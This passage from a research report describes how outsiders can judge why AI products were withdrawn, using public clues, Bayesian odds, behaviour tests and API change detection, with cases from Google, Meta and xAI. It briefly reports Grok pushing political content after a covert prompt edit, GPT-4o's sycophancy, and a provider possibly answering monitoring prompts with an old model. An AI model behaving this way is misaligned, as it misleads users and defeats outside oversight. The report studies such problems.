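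Individual labels can also mislead anyone counting withdrawals. An entry about ChatGPT falsely describing a Norwegian man as a murderer has a restriction label because the same article mentioned that Apple had suspended its news summary tool in the UK. The entry about the technology site CNET has no restriction label, even though the site's owner paused AI-written articles after readers found errors and copied phrasing.

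To check the first step, the researchers had a second AI model compare 375 of the extracted statements with their source articles. It judged 325 (86.7%) faithful. Most of the errors left out a hedge or an attribution, so a company's claim that it had done something could be recorded as fact. This is a problem for outsiders interested in stated reasons. The labels also do not distinguish actions that companies announced from actions they carried out.

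Only 288 labels (1.2%) are for denial, which includes rejecting responsibility, disputing that any harm occurred and refusing to act. This is weak evidence that companies are candid, because journalists report explicit denials but rarely report silence. Popchanovska and colleagues think their figure for avoidance and denial is probably too low for this reason. The data may overstate lawsuits and regulators' orders, which are public and newsworthy. Articles seldom mention that a company retrained a model or changed an internal policy.

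### How editors mark what they don't know

Editors of incident databases have had to find ways to record causes they cannot confirm. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed a method for the AI Incident Database. An annotator first records what the system was for, which is nearly always known, and looks up earlier incidents involving similar systems. The annotator then uses those cases and expert knowledge to infer how the system probably worked and which technical faults could have caused the failure, linking each conclusion to a passage in a report and explaining the reasoning.

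The paper's summary refers to "potential and likely" causes, but annotators can mark a cause only as "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (above-average confidence). Across the first 41 incidents, 51% of the marks were "potential", even though the annotators were specialists. Later annotators can upgrade or downgrade a mark when new evidence appears.

Other parts of the AI Incident Database handle uncertainty more simply. A separate classification of harms lets annotators answer "Maybe" when, for example, a report does not make clear whether the system had reached users. Editors write cautious titles and briefly note any uncertainty that a colleague could not otherwise reconstruct. Paeth and colleagues argue that compulsory reporting would not remove this uncertainty, because a developer may have lost the relevant logs or never collected them.

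These marks apply to the causes of a failure, but researchers could also use them for the reasons for a withdrawal. Marking Chappidi and Singh's 91 cases this way would separate abandonments where the organisation or a court named the harm from those where a researcher inferred its role from the coverage. Readers could then see how much of the 89% is based on inference.

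## Weighing the public clues

When a company withdraws a chatbot or a search feature, outsiders usually have no defect report to read, and incident databases rarely record the reason. They have to infer it from when the company acted, how much warning it gave, what it kept running and how it explained itself. Each clue is weak and easy to overrate, so it helps to have a method for combining them.

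### What to look for

| Clue | If harm was a reason | If the reasons were only commercial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Soon after complaints, a reporter's questions or a lawsuit | At the end of a contract or budget period, or when a successor launches |
| Notice | Hours, or none | Weeks or months, often with advice on what to use instead |
| What stays available | The risky part goes, or the most vulnerable users lose it first | The costly part goes, and paying customers keep it longest |
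| The substitute | Has new limits or warnings aimed at the alleged harm | Is cheaper or more popular, with the same limits as before |
| Countries | The change follows regulators, lawsuits or places where people were hurt | The change follows revenue or running costs |
| Explanations over time | Shift as new facts come out | Gain detail but stay consistent |
| Similar products | The company also fixes others with the same fault | Others with the same fault carry on |
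| Wording | May name a risk or a missing safeguard, but often doesn't | Names use, cost or simplicity |

A withdrawal soon after a damaging story is stronger evidence of a safety cause when the company rarely gets bad press. Suppose a safety-driven withdrawal has an 80% chance of coming within 30 days of such a story. If damaging stories appear at random about once every 60 days, a purely commercial withdrawal has a 39% chance of doing the same, so this timing is only about twice as likely if the cause was safety. For a company with one such story a year, the 39% falls to 8%, and the timing is ten times as likely if the cause was safety. The largest AI companies attract so much criticism that almost any withdrawal will closely follow some of it.

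The order of events can also mislead. Reporters usually ask a company for comment before they publish, and lawyers often write to it before they sue, so a withdrawal a few days before a story or lawsuit may be a response to it. A long delay between the first report of harm and a withdrawal doesn't rule out harm as the reason, since drugs withdrawn over side effects were often withdrawn years after the first report.

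Short notice suggests urgency, but mainly for products that people rely on. A company can drop a free experiment overnight because nobody has built anything on it. The urgency can also have a cause unrelated to harm, such as a copyright dispute. And a company may give long notice for a product it considers harmful if it thinks an abrupt end would distress people who depend on the product.

When an AI feature is withdrawn from one product but stays available elsewhere, outsiders should consider whether the danger was specific to that product. Google withdrew AI image features from two products while keeping its image generator, Nano Banana, available elsewhere. Android Central's *It looks like Google wants you to look at Nano Banana* reports that Google removed the AI image features from Pixel Studio, an app on its phones, and sent users to Nano Banana in the Gemini app instead. People could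 still make the same kinds of picture, so Google probably wanted one product instead of two. Google also removed Nano Banana from Google Earth, its satellite map. In that case, critics had objected to fake images inside a map that people use to check facts, and removing the generator from the map dealt with that objection.

New safeguards in a replacement are stronger evidence that an alleged harm led to the withdrawal if they address that harm. Companies improve the safety scores of most new models, so a general claim that the replacement is safer is weak evidence, as it was when OpenAI removed the GPT-5 router.

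Differences in a product's availability between countries can be very informative when a regulator has acted in only one of them, as in Italy's ChatGPT case. A worldwide withdrawal is harder to interpret, because the company may have thought the product dangerous everywhere or may just not have wanted to maintain two versions.

When a company changes its explanation, outsiders should check whether the new explanation adds to the old one or contradicts it. If the company cites low use in November and simplicity in March, it has added a reason, and both can be true. But calling its safeguards adequate and then withdrawing the product to strengthen them is a contradiction.

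A similar product is a useful comparison only if it has the same suspected fault. Even then, a company may withdraw only the one that reporters wrote about, or keep a risky product because it earns far more.

Companies often give commercial reasons for a withdrawal whatever the actual cause, and the drug records show that they often leave harm out of their explanations. A statement that cites safety is stronger evidence of the cause, because admitting a safety problem can hurt the company. A flat denial that safety played a part is evidence of intermediate strength. It counts against a safety cause because a false denial is riskier than citing low usage, but some companies will take that risk.

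### How employment courts detect pretext

US courts use several of the same clues in employment discrimination cases. An employer who fires someone because of their race will rarely admit it, so judges and juries have to infer the motive. The Supreme Court set out the usual procedure in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The worker first presents facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then give a lawful reason, and the worker can try to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason given to hide the real one. Workers commonly point to suspicious timing, shifting explanations, and "comparators", colleagues who did much the same thing and kept their jobs.

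Courts also limit these inferences. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a retaliation case, the Supreme Court held that timing alone must be "very close" to suggest a cause, and that a gap of 20 months suggested none. It added that an employer's going ahead with a plan it was already considering is not evidence of retaliation. Similarly, if a roadmap or announcement of an AI product's withdrawal predates the complaints, that should count heavily against the complaints being the cause.

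In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Court held that a worker who disproves the employer's stated reason does not automatically win, because the employer may have been hiding something other than discrimination. *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000) clarified that a jury may still infer discrimination from the false reason together with the worker's other evidence. Similarly, if a company says it withdrew a model because of low usage, proof that the model was popular would make it more likely that harm was the real reason, but the company might instead have been hiding high costs or a dispute with a supplier.

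An outsider's task is harder than that of a worker suing for discrimination, because the employer has to give a reason and hand over documents, while an AI company can ignore a journalist. Pretext is also mostly about false reasons, and a company's explanation for a withdrawal is often true but incomplete. A 1991 amendment to federal discrimination law is a closer match. It lets a worker win by showing that race or sex was "a motivating factor", even if the employer had other motives too. That standard is broader than this report's definition of an actual reason, since a factor can motivate an employer who would have done the same thing without it.

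### Four tests and one formula

In political science, process tracing is the close study of evidence about why something happened in a single case. Political scientists sort evidence by how likely it would be if an explanation were true, and how likely if it were false. This gives four kinds of test, shown here with invented probabilities. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

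| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if harm was a reason | Chance if it wasn't | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

Most of the eight clues are straws in the wind, which make an explanation slightly more or less likely. A hoop test is a test that an explanation has to pass. For example, if a newspaper story prompted a withdrawal, the company must have known about the story before it decided. Showing that it knew proves little, because companies know about most stories that concern them, but showing that it didn't know would nearly rule out the explanation.

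A smoking gun works the opposite way. An internal message ordering the removal because users were getting hurt would be very strong evidence that harm was the reason, but failing to find one is almost no evidence against it, since such messages seldom become public. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, cautions that even a smoking gun does not definitively rule out other explanations. A doubly decisive test both confirms one explanation and excludes the rest. A complete record of the meeting where the company made the decision might do that, but outsiders almost never get one.

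Bayes' rule combines the results. In its odds form, it is

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds of 1:4 mean a 20% chance that harm was a reason. The prior odds should come from the base rate, before anyone looks at the details of the case. Each new piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that harm was a reason, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

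*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives guidelines for applying this rule openly to qualitative research, including that the competing explanations must exclude each other. "Safety" and "low use" don't meet this requirement, because both can be true of the same withdrawal. An outsider could instead compare "harm was among the actual reasons" with "harm was not among them", which exclude each other and together cover every case.

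### "What People Suggest"

In March 2025 Google added a feature called What People Suggest to health searches on mobile phones in the United States. It used AI to collect advice posted by people with the searcher's condition on sites such as Reddit, Quora and X, and sorted it by theme. Google's example was a person with arthritis who wanted to know how others with arthritis exercise.

A year later the feature was gone. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Removes "What People Suggest" Health SERP Feature* (17 March 2026) relays Google's confirmation to The Guardian, which broke the story. Schoon's *Google scraps 'What people suggest' feature that pulled health tips from Reddit* quotes the company as saying it had "turned down" the feature months earlier as part of a broader simplification of the results page, "which we shared publicly". A spokesperson added, "It had nothing to do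 with the quality or safety of the feature".

According to TechSpot, when The Guardian asked where Google had shared this, the spokesperson pointed to a blog post from the previous November. *Here's an update on our efforts to simplify the search results page* (5 November 2025) said Google was starting to phase out features that "aren't being used very often" and added little value. It did not mention What People Suggest.

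An obvious possibility is that Google dropped What People Suggest because of criticism of a different feature, AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many search results. At the start of January 2026, The Guardian published an investigation that found misleading medical advice in these summaries. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the problem, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), dated 2 January. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, which experts said was the opposite of correct advice. Google disputed parts of the reporting, but later that month it stopped showing overviews for two searches about liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

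That theory passes a hoop test only if Google removed the feature after the investigation. If Google removed it in November or December, the published investigation cannot have been the reason, although questions from reporters might just have reached Google before the end of December. In mid-March, Google said the removal had happened "months ago", which could mean November or mid-January. Press reports don't establish the date. Android Authority's *Google is finally killing its search tool* says that the experiment ended "as of today", but that seems to refer to the day the news came out, and it conflicts with Google's account. A dated screenshot of a health search from December could show whether the feature was still running then.

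A removal in November would rule out only the investigation as the cause. Google could still have received complaints directly or had bad results from internal tests, so an outsider has to look at the other clues.

One clue is how well What People Suggest fits the November clear-out. Search Engine Land's *Google to remove more search features including practice problems, nutrition facts* lists examples Google gave reporters of what it was removing, including nutrition facts, a TV season selector and the status of local bikeshare stations. Google described them as small, rarely used elements, many of which had no official name. What People Suggest looks out of place in that group because it had a name and Google had launched it at its annual health event, though Google had made clear that the list was incomplete. The feature's absence from the post is much weaker evidence, because the post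 didn't name any features.

On the other side, there is good evidence that few people used the feature. Millenson (2025), in *Dr. Google Starts Sharing Regular Folks' Advice As Chatbots Loom*, describes repeated trouble getting it to appear, even with searches copied from a demonstration by Michael Howell, then Google's chief clinical officer. Users also had to scroll down to find it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes 'What People Suggest,' Expands Health AI Tools* (2026) reports that three people familiar with the matter told The Guardian that Google had pulled the feature after a trial run. Companies end trials for many reasons, so this fits either explanation.

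### Putting numbers on it

The following numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and another reader could reasonably choose others.

- Prior odds of 1:4. Before looking at any details, assume that harm contributes to one in five withdrawals of this kind.
- A ratio of 2 for the poor fit with the November list. Say there is an 80% chance of such a mismatch if Google was using the clear-out as cover for a safety decision, and 40% if it wasn't.
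- A ratio of 1/3 for the denial. Say 90% of companies with no safety reason would deny one when asked, and 30% of companies that had one would do the same.
- A ratio of 1.5 for timing. Google removed the feature at some point between November and March, a period that includes the January criticism.

Multiplying the ratios gives 2 × 1/3 × 1.5 = 1, so the odds stay at 1:4, and an outsider should be as suspicious as before reading the clues.

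The result depends on the inputs, so the table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values above.

| Input | Range tried | Chance that harm was a reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior odds | 1:9 to 1:2 | 10% to 33% |
| Poor fit with the list | 1 to 3 | 11% to 27% |
| Denial | 1/5 to 2/3 | 13% to 33% |
| Timing | 0.5 to 3 | 8% to 33% |

Using the lowest value for every input gives an answer of about 1%, and using the highest gives 75%. Both are hard to defend because they require every judgment to be wrong in the same direction, but they show that the public evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

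The timing clue has a range of ratios because the date Google removed the feature is unknown. Proof that Google removed it before January might justify a ratio of 0.5, which would bring the probability down to 8%. Proof that Google removed it soon after the investigation might justify a ratio of 3, which would put the probability at 33%. A dated screenshot would therefore help more than any further analysis of Google's wording.

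A later change slightly favours Google's account. In May 2026, Google began adding previews of online discussions and social media posts to its AI answers (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). A company that had just decided that advice from strangers was too dangerous would probably have been slower to bring it back. But the announcement doesn't mention health, and its example is about photographing the northern lights. The previews also name the author or the community, which could be a modest safeguard or just a way to help people find the discussion.

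Google also kept AI Overviews for health questions. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions for *Does the Citation Matter?* and got an overview for 96.4%. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims that a good answer should avoid, and an AI grader found at least one of them in 22.2% of the corresponding overviews. If Google tolerates such errors in its most prominent AI feature, a similar risk may not be why it removed a minor one. But Google would lose far more by removing AI Overviews, so the comparison is loose. Giving these later events a combined likelihood ratio of 0.8 would lower the estimate from 20% to 17%.

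The calculation also leaves out an indirect way safety could have mattered. Google had designed What People Suggest not to appear for possible emergencies such as heart attacks, or for questions about prescription drugs. A second AI system filtered out potentially harmful claims. If so few people saw the feature because of those limits, the risk of harm helped cause the low use, which in turn led Google to remove it. The spokesperson's denial could then still be sincere. This is speculation, since no published figures show how many searches the limits blocked.

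### Counting the same clue twice

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each clue adds new information. Suppose an outsider lists the January investigation, Google's removal of the liver-test overviews and a series of articles that mention both alongside What People Suggest, and gives each a ratio of 1.5. The probability rises from 20% to about 46%. But the removal and the articles' mentions of it both stem from the investigation. Whatever Google's reason for dropping What People Suggest, it would have removed the liver-test overviews, and reporters would have brought them up in March. Once the outsider has counted the investigation, the other two clues should have ratios close to 1.

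Google's November post, its talk of "simplification" and its explicit denial are related evidence for a commercial reason, because all three come from the same company and its March statement relies on the post. Treating them as independent and giving each a ratio of 1/3 would cut the probability too far, to about 3%. The post has some independent value because Google wrote it before the investigation came out, but much less than a second witness would have.

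Headlines can add to the confusion because readers may mistake a guess about the cause for evidence. eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* implies in its title that the backlash led Google to remove the feature, but the article reports that Google denied this.

### Google Earth: a visible trigger

On 30 July 2026 Google added Nano Banana to Google Earth for web users worldwide. Users could type whatever they wanted to see, and the tool would draw it onto real satellite imagery. In the launch announcement, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) suggests picturing Pompeii before the eruption or a cabin by a lake.

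Almost at once, Henk van Ess, a researcher who specialises in checking online material, asked the tool for images of a nuclear plant in Iran, refugees at the Mexican border and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. He told NPR that it refused nothing (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). NPR's reporters also easily made pictures of a flooded US Capitol complex and of fire on Kharg Island in Iran. Investigators who use satellite images to verify reports of attacks were alarmed that anyone could now fake such images in seconds. They also worried that governments would find it easier to dismiss real images as fake.

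Google at first defended the tool, saying that every image carried an invisible watermark and that it blocked harmful topics. On 31 July, a day after the launch, Google announced that people were sharing images that "appear to violate our policies" and that it was rolling the feature back "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails".

The company's admission of a safety problem is nearly conclusive evidence that it withdrew the feature over harm. If a company that withdraws a feature over harm has a 50% chance of saying so, and a company with purely commercial reasons has a 1% chance of inventing a safety problem, the admission is 50 times as likely when harm was the reason. That raises prior odds of 1:4 to 12.5:1, or a 93% probability. Even prior odds of 1:9 give 85%. The timing supports the same conclusion, since a company could hardly have found out within a day that a worldwide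 launch had failed commercially.

Google may have cared more about its reputation than about fake satellite images, but the risk of harm would still be a real reason for withdrawing its Earth AI feature, as it was for Meta's image tool. *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) reports that Google did not immediately answer when asked whether the feature would return.

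Outsiders had much more to go on with Google Earth than with What People Suggest, although the same company ran both. They could see the Google Earth fault, then the criticism, then the reversal, all within two days. They don't know when What People Suggest was removed, and nobody has published an example of harm from it.

### Is this just suspicion with numbers?

A sceptic could object that the numbers make a guess look scientific. Anyone who distrusts Google can choose high ratios and get the answer they want. The base rate is also a guess, because incident databases can't supply it.

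*A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett, 2022) cites a reply by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys that Bayesian analysis makes visible the judgments researchers had to make anyway. Someone who calls Google's explanation "obviously a cover story" has also judged how often companies lie, but hasn't written down a figure that others can dispute. This is a good argument for stating the numbers, though stating them doesn't make them accurate.

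If an observation makes a safety cause more likely, its absence must make one less likely. Suppose 80% of safety-driven withdrawals happen without notice, compared with 40% of other withdrawals. A withdrawal without notice then doubles the odds of a safety cause. A withdrawal with notice cuts those odds to a third of what they were, because 20% of safety-driven withdrawals come with notice, compared with 60% of others. Someone who treats a sudden removal as panic and a gradual one as a cover-up breaks this rule by counting both as evidence of a safety cause.

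An outsider should therefore decide in advance what would count against a safety cause. For What People Suggest, the list might include:

- a record showing that the feature had already gone by December 2025;
- usage figures from its first months that were low even for the searches on which Google allowed it to appear;
- the removal of similar features for harmless subjects, such as travel or cooking, at the same time;
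- the return of the same format for health questions with no added safeguards.

The usage figures would not exclude harm as a further reason, but they would make Google's explanation sufficient without it.

The outsider should also report a range, such as "Probably not, with estimates from about 8% to 33%", and show which assumption produces each end. A single figure, such as "There is a 20% chance that harm was a reason", suggests a precision that nobody has. Giving the combined ratio separately from the prior is better still, because readers can then apply the same evidence to their own starting point. For What People Suggest, that ratio is about 1, and changing one clue at a time moves it between roughly 0.3 and 2. A reader who thinks that harm lies behind half of all such withdrawals would therefore end up at about 50%, or anywhere from 25% to 67% if one of the clues has been misjudged.

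## Testing and inspecting the product from outside

Outsiders can test whether a product's behaviour changed while both the old and new versions are still available. If the product is a phone app, they can also read its code. This evidence is usually firmer than a release note or a suspicious date, but it mostly shows what the company changed and when, and only indirectly why.

### A before-and-after test

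Suppose a company replaces a chatbot model after complaints about dangerous medical advice, and cites only running costs. An outsider could test whether the advice improved in five steps:

1. Write a fixed set of prompts, say 200 medical questions like those people complained about, and define an unsafe answer before seeing any results.
2. Put every prompt to both versions, with the same settings and in a fresh conversation each time.
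3. Repeat each prompt several times if the budget allows, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on each occasion.
4. Remove anything that shows which version wrote an answer, then shuffle the answers before grading them. Graders who know which version is newer may go easier on it.
5. Compare the two rates of unsafe answers.

Say the old version responds unsafely to 30% of the 200 prompts (60) and the new one to 12% (24), with one answer per prompt. The difference is 18 percentage points. Some difference would arise by luck even between identical models, and the standard error measures how large it would typically be:

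√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.04, or about 4 points.

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z ≈ 4.5. If the two versions were equally safe, a gap this large would appear less than once in 100,000 tests. The true improvement is probably between 10 and 26 percentage points. A much smaller test would provide only weak evidence. With 6 unsafe answers out of 20 before the change and 2 out of 20 after, z is only 1.6, and chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in ten.

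This formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both versions received the same prompts. A more sensitive test counts only the prompts on which the verdict changed. If 42 prompts went from unsafe to safe and 6 went from safe to unsafe, z is (42 − 6) ÷ √(42 + 6), or about 5.2. If the tester collects ten answers to each of 200 prompts, answers to the same prompt will tend to resemble each other, so the 2,000 results are not independent. The tester should first work out a rate for each prompt and then compare those rates.

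A z of 4.5 shows that behaviour on these prompts changed, but not why the company acted. It may have set out to fix the medical advice, or it may have bought a cheaper model that happened to be more cautious.

Control prompts can narrow this down a little. The tester could add questions on subjects nobody had complained about, such as tax or car repairs, where the old model also gave some bad answers. If bad answers fell by about the same amount everywhere, the new model is probably just better in general. If they fell only for medical questions, the company probably worked on that fault. That raises the odds that harm was a reason for the change, but a company replacing a model to save money might well have fixed a known fault at the same time. The same test would work for other faults, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

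### Detecting a change nobody announced

An outsider can only run a before-and-after test if they know that the product has changed. Many developers use a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to the provider's computers, and the provider can change the model there without telling them.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was an early and widely read attempt to measure such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several sets of questions. In the first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the model's default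 guess had changed, and neither version was good at the task. A safety test that contains only dangerous requests has the same weakness, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

OpenAI had labelled those two versions as different, so the study measured the size of a known change. Watching for unknown changes means repeating a test for months, which gets expensive with long question sets. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

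Their own method needs far fewer words. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and some APIs return the highest ones. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the logarithms of the returned probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the tester averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the tester pools all the results, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

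OpenRouter connects users to many providers, and each model served by one provider is called an endpoint. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach there reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore developed a second method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, that uses only the model's replies. It relies on prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, the model answers most prompts the same way every time, but on a tied prompt it switches between two answers. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of the two answers.

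To find tied prompts, the tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then repeats these prompts in later checks. Even if the provider has changed nothing, three replies to a tied prompt will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, so a single prompt gives too many false alarms. With five prompts, the probability that all five get unanimous replies by chance is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

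Both studies tested their methods on open models that the researchers had altered by known amounts, for example with a little extra training. The score in the table is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Prompts sent each hour | Score | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 algebra questions | 100 | 0.88 | $332 |
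| Comparing 50-token answers | 25 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 1 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The score for tied prompts comes from the later study, which used more models and a different range of alterations, so small differences from the other scores mean little. A score of 0.9 also doesn't determine the rate of false alarms, because a tester can always reduce them by accepting more missed changes.

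Outsiders testing a live service don't know whether the model has actually changed. Chauvin and colleagues used token probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They asked four providers about some of the earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Using tied prompts, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of the eight, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

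Neither method can distinguish a new model from a new graphics chip. Some changes are also accidental. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded replies from its Claude models for weeks before anyone identified the cause, and at their peak the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An alarm is therefore best used as a signal to run the slower before-and-after test. It also supplies a date, which can be very useful. The unknown removal date was the largest gap in the evidence on What People Suggest.

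Providers can also interfere with these tests, deliberately or not. A provider that recognised the monitoring prompts could keep answering them with the old model. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test impossible there. Tied prompts fail where a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token. An unchanged API also does not prove that the consumer chatbot stayed the same, because the chatbot's version of the model may have different instructions.

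### When the old version is gone

All these methods compare the present with a record of the past. Once a company has withdrawn a model, outsiders usually can't create that record, because the model ran on the company's own computers. The tied-prompt method, for instance, starts from 50 reference replies to each prompt, which outsiders have to collect before the model is withdrawn.

Advance notice of a withdrawal gives testers time to record a baseline. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' warning before removing GPT-4.5, which was long enough to run 200 prompts on it many times. When a company pulls a product within hours, a baseline exists only if somebody was already collecting one, and harm is more likely to have been a reason for these sudden withdrawals. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes by comparing the statistical distributions of features of saved text, proposes that developers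 share the work through community-run observatories. An observatory would be more useful for explaining withdrawals if it also stored replies to a standard set of safety prompts, since a grader could find nothing unsafe in one-token replies to the letter "x".

Without such an archive, outsiders have to make do with whatever survives.

Some companies sell fixed versions of a model through their API with a date in the name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and may keep selling them after the chatbot has switched to a different model. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in that version, or in any other OpenAI endpoint they followed, between June and December 2025. They did detect a change in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure, so the same model can be stable at one provider and not at another. Models with public weights are the safest case, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can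 keep testing them after every provider has dropped the model, though without the instructions and filters that a provider may have added.

Screenshots and exported chats can prove that a model once gave a particular answer. They are a poor guide to how often it did so, because people save the answers that shock them. For the same reason, rerunning the prompts behind those answers can make a model look as if it has improved when it hasn't. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question unsafely 30% of the time, and users post 100 of its unsafe answers. If a tester puts the same 100 questions to the unchanged model, about 30 of the new answers will be unsafe, and the rate will seem to have fallen from 100% to 30%.

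Services such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of release notes, help pages and lists of available models. If a feature appears in a help page saved on 3 March but is missing from the copy saved on 20 March, the company edited the page between those dates, though it may have removed the feature earlier. Archived pages are most useful for checking whether a company has quietly reworded its explanation for a withdrawal or rollback, but they do not preserve a chatbot's behaviour.

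### Meta's face-recognition code

Apps leave a better record than chatbots do, because each version is a file that people install on their own phones. Anyone who kept the old file can unpack it and compare it with the new one.

On 4 June 2026 WIRED published *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses to Millions of Phones*. Its reporters had examined Meta AI, the companion app for Meta's smart glasses, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. They found most of an unreleased system that Meta called NameTag. According to the article, the system used three AI models: one to find faces in the camera's view, one to crop them and one to turn each into a numerical signature, or faceprint. The app would then compare the faceprint with others stored on the phone, alert the wearer to a match and save unrecognised faces in a folder marked "pending". Its core parts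 had been in the app since January. Two outside researchers reproduced key parts of the analysis, and one later got the system to recognise a photograph of the philosopher Michel Foucault.

Meta released a new version of the app the next day, and WIRED compared it with the version from the day of the report. The new version no longer contained the face-recognition libraries, the code that ran the recognition process, the "Person recognized" alert or the folder for unidentified faces. Only fragments remained, including a menu label for developers and a dead link.

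The comparison therefore established what Meta had removed and the date to within a day, but it could not establish the reason. Meta did not answer when WIRED asked why it had made the change and whether it had planned to do so before the story came out. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, had responded to the first report by writing that "the feature does not exist". After the removal he called it "purely exploratory" and said that Meta had made no final decision, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

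Others explained the removal with more certainty than the evidence allows. The headline of The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* adds that Meta "denied the timing was related", but the article reports only that Meta did not answer. *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, announced a victory. Quintin was also one of the researchers who had checked WIRED's findings.

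Publicity probably decided when Meta removed the code, which had been in the app for about five months. If Meta had planned to remove it anyway, and any day in that period was equally likely, the chance of the removal falling on the day after the report would be less than 1%. Earlier pressure had not led Meta to remove the core components, which were still in the app in May. The New York Times had revealed the project in February, and in March three senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, demanding details, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026).

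WIRED's story was about a risk to the people whose faces the glasses would capture, so that risk was very probably one reason for the timing, even if Meta was mainly worried about lawsuits. Meta had paid $650 million to settle an earlier face-recognition case brought by Illinois users and had agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in another. It may also have wanted to stop outsiders from reading more of the code.

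The removal also does not prove that Meta dropped the project. In July its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described on a podcast how NameTag would identify people the wearer had already met, and said it "would be a great feature". A spokesperson told WIRED that Meta was still exploring the idea. Outsiders can compare only the code that Meta ships, not what its engineers keep in internal versions, and Meta would not tell WIRED whether it had already built the database of faces that the system needed.

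### Grok's published instructions

Most chatbots follow a system prompt, which is text that the company places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Users never see this text, and the company can change it in minutes without changing the model. Three times in 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, misbehaved on the social network X after someone had changed its instructions. xAI rolled back the change each time. It blamed individual employees for the first two incidents and a faulty update for the third.

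In February Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed xAI's review process, and the company did not name them, as Neowin (2025) noted. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

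xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and which keeps a dated record of every edit. It said that the public would be able to review "every prompt change that we make to Grok", in a statement reproduced by IT-Online. Few companies do this. When *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* appeared that month, xAI and Anthropic were two of the only major AI companies its reporters had found to publish theirs.

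This came too late to verify the May explanation. Outsiders could read the restored prompt and see that it contained no order to discuss South Africa, but they had no copy of the prompt from 14 May and no way to learn who had edited it. As with a withdrawn model, they needed a record for comparison made before the change was reversed.

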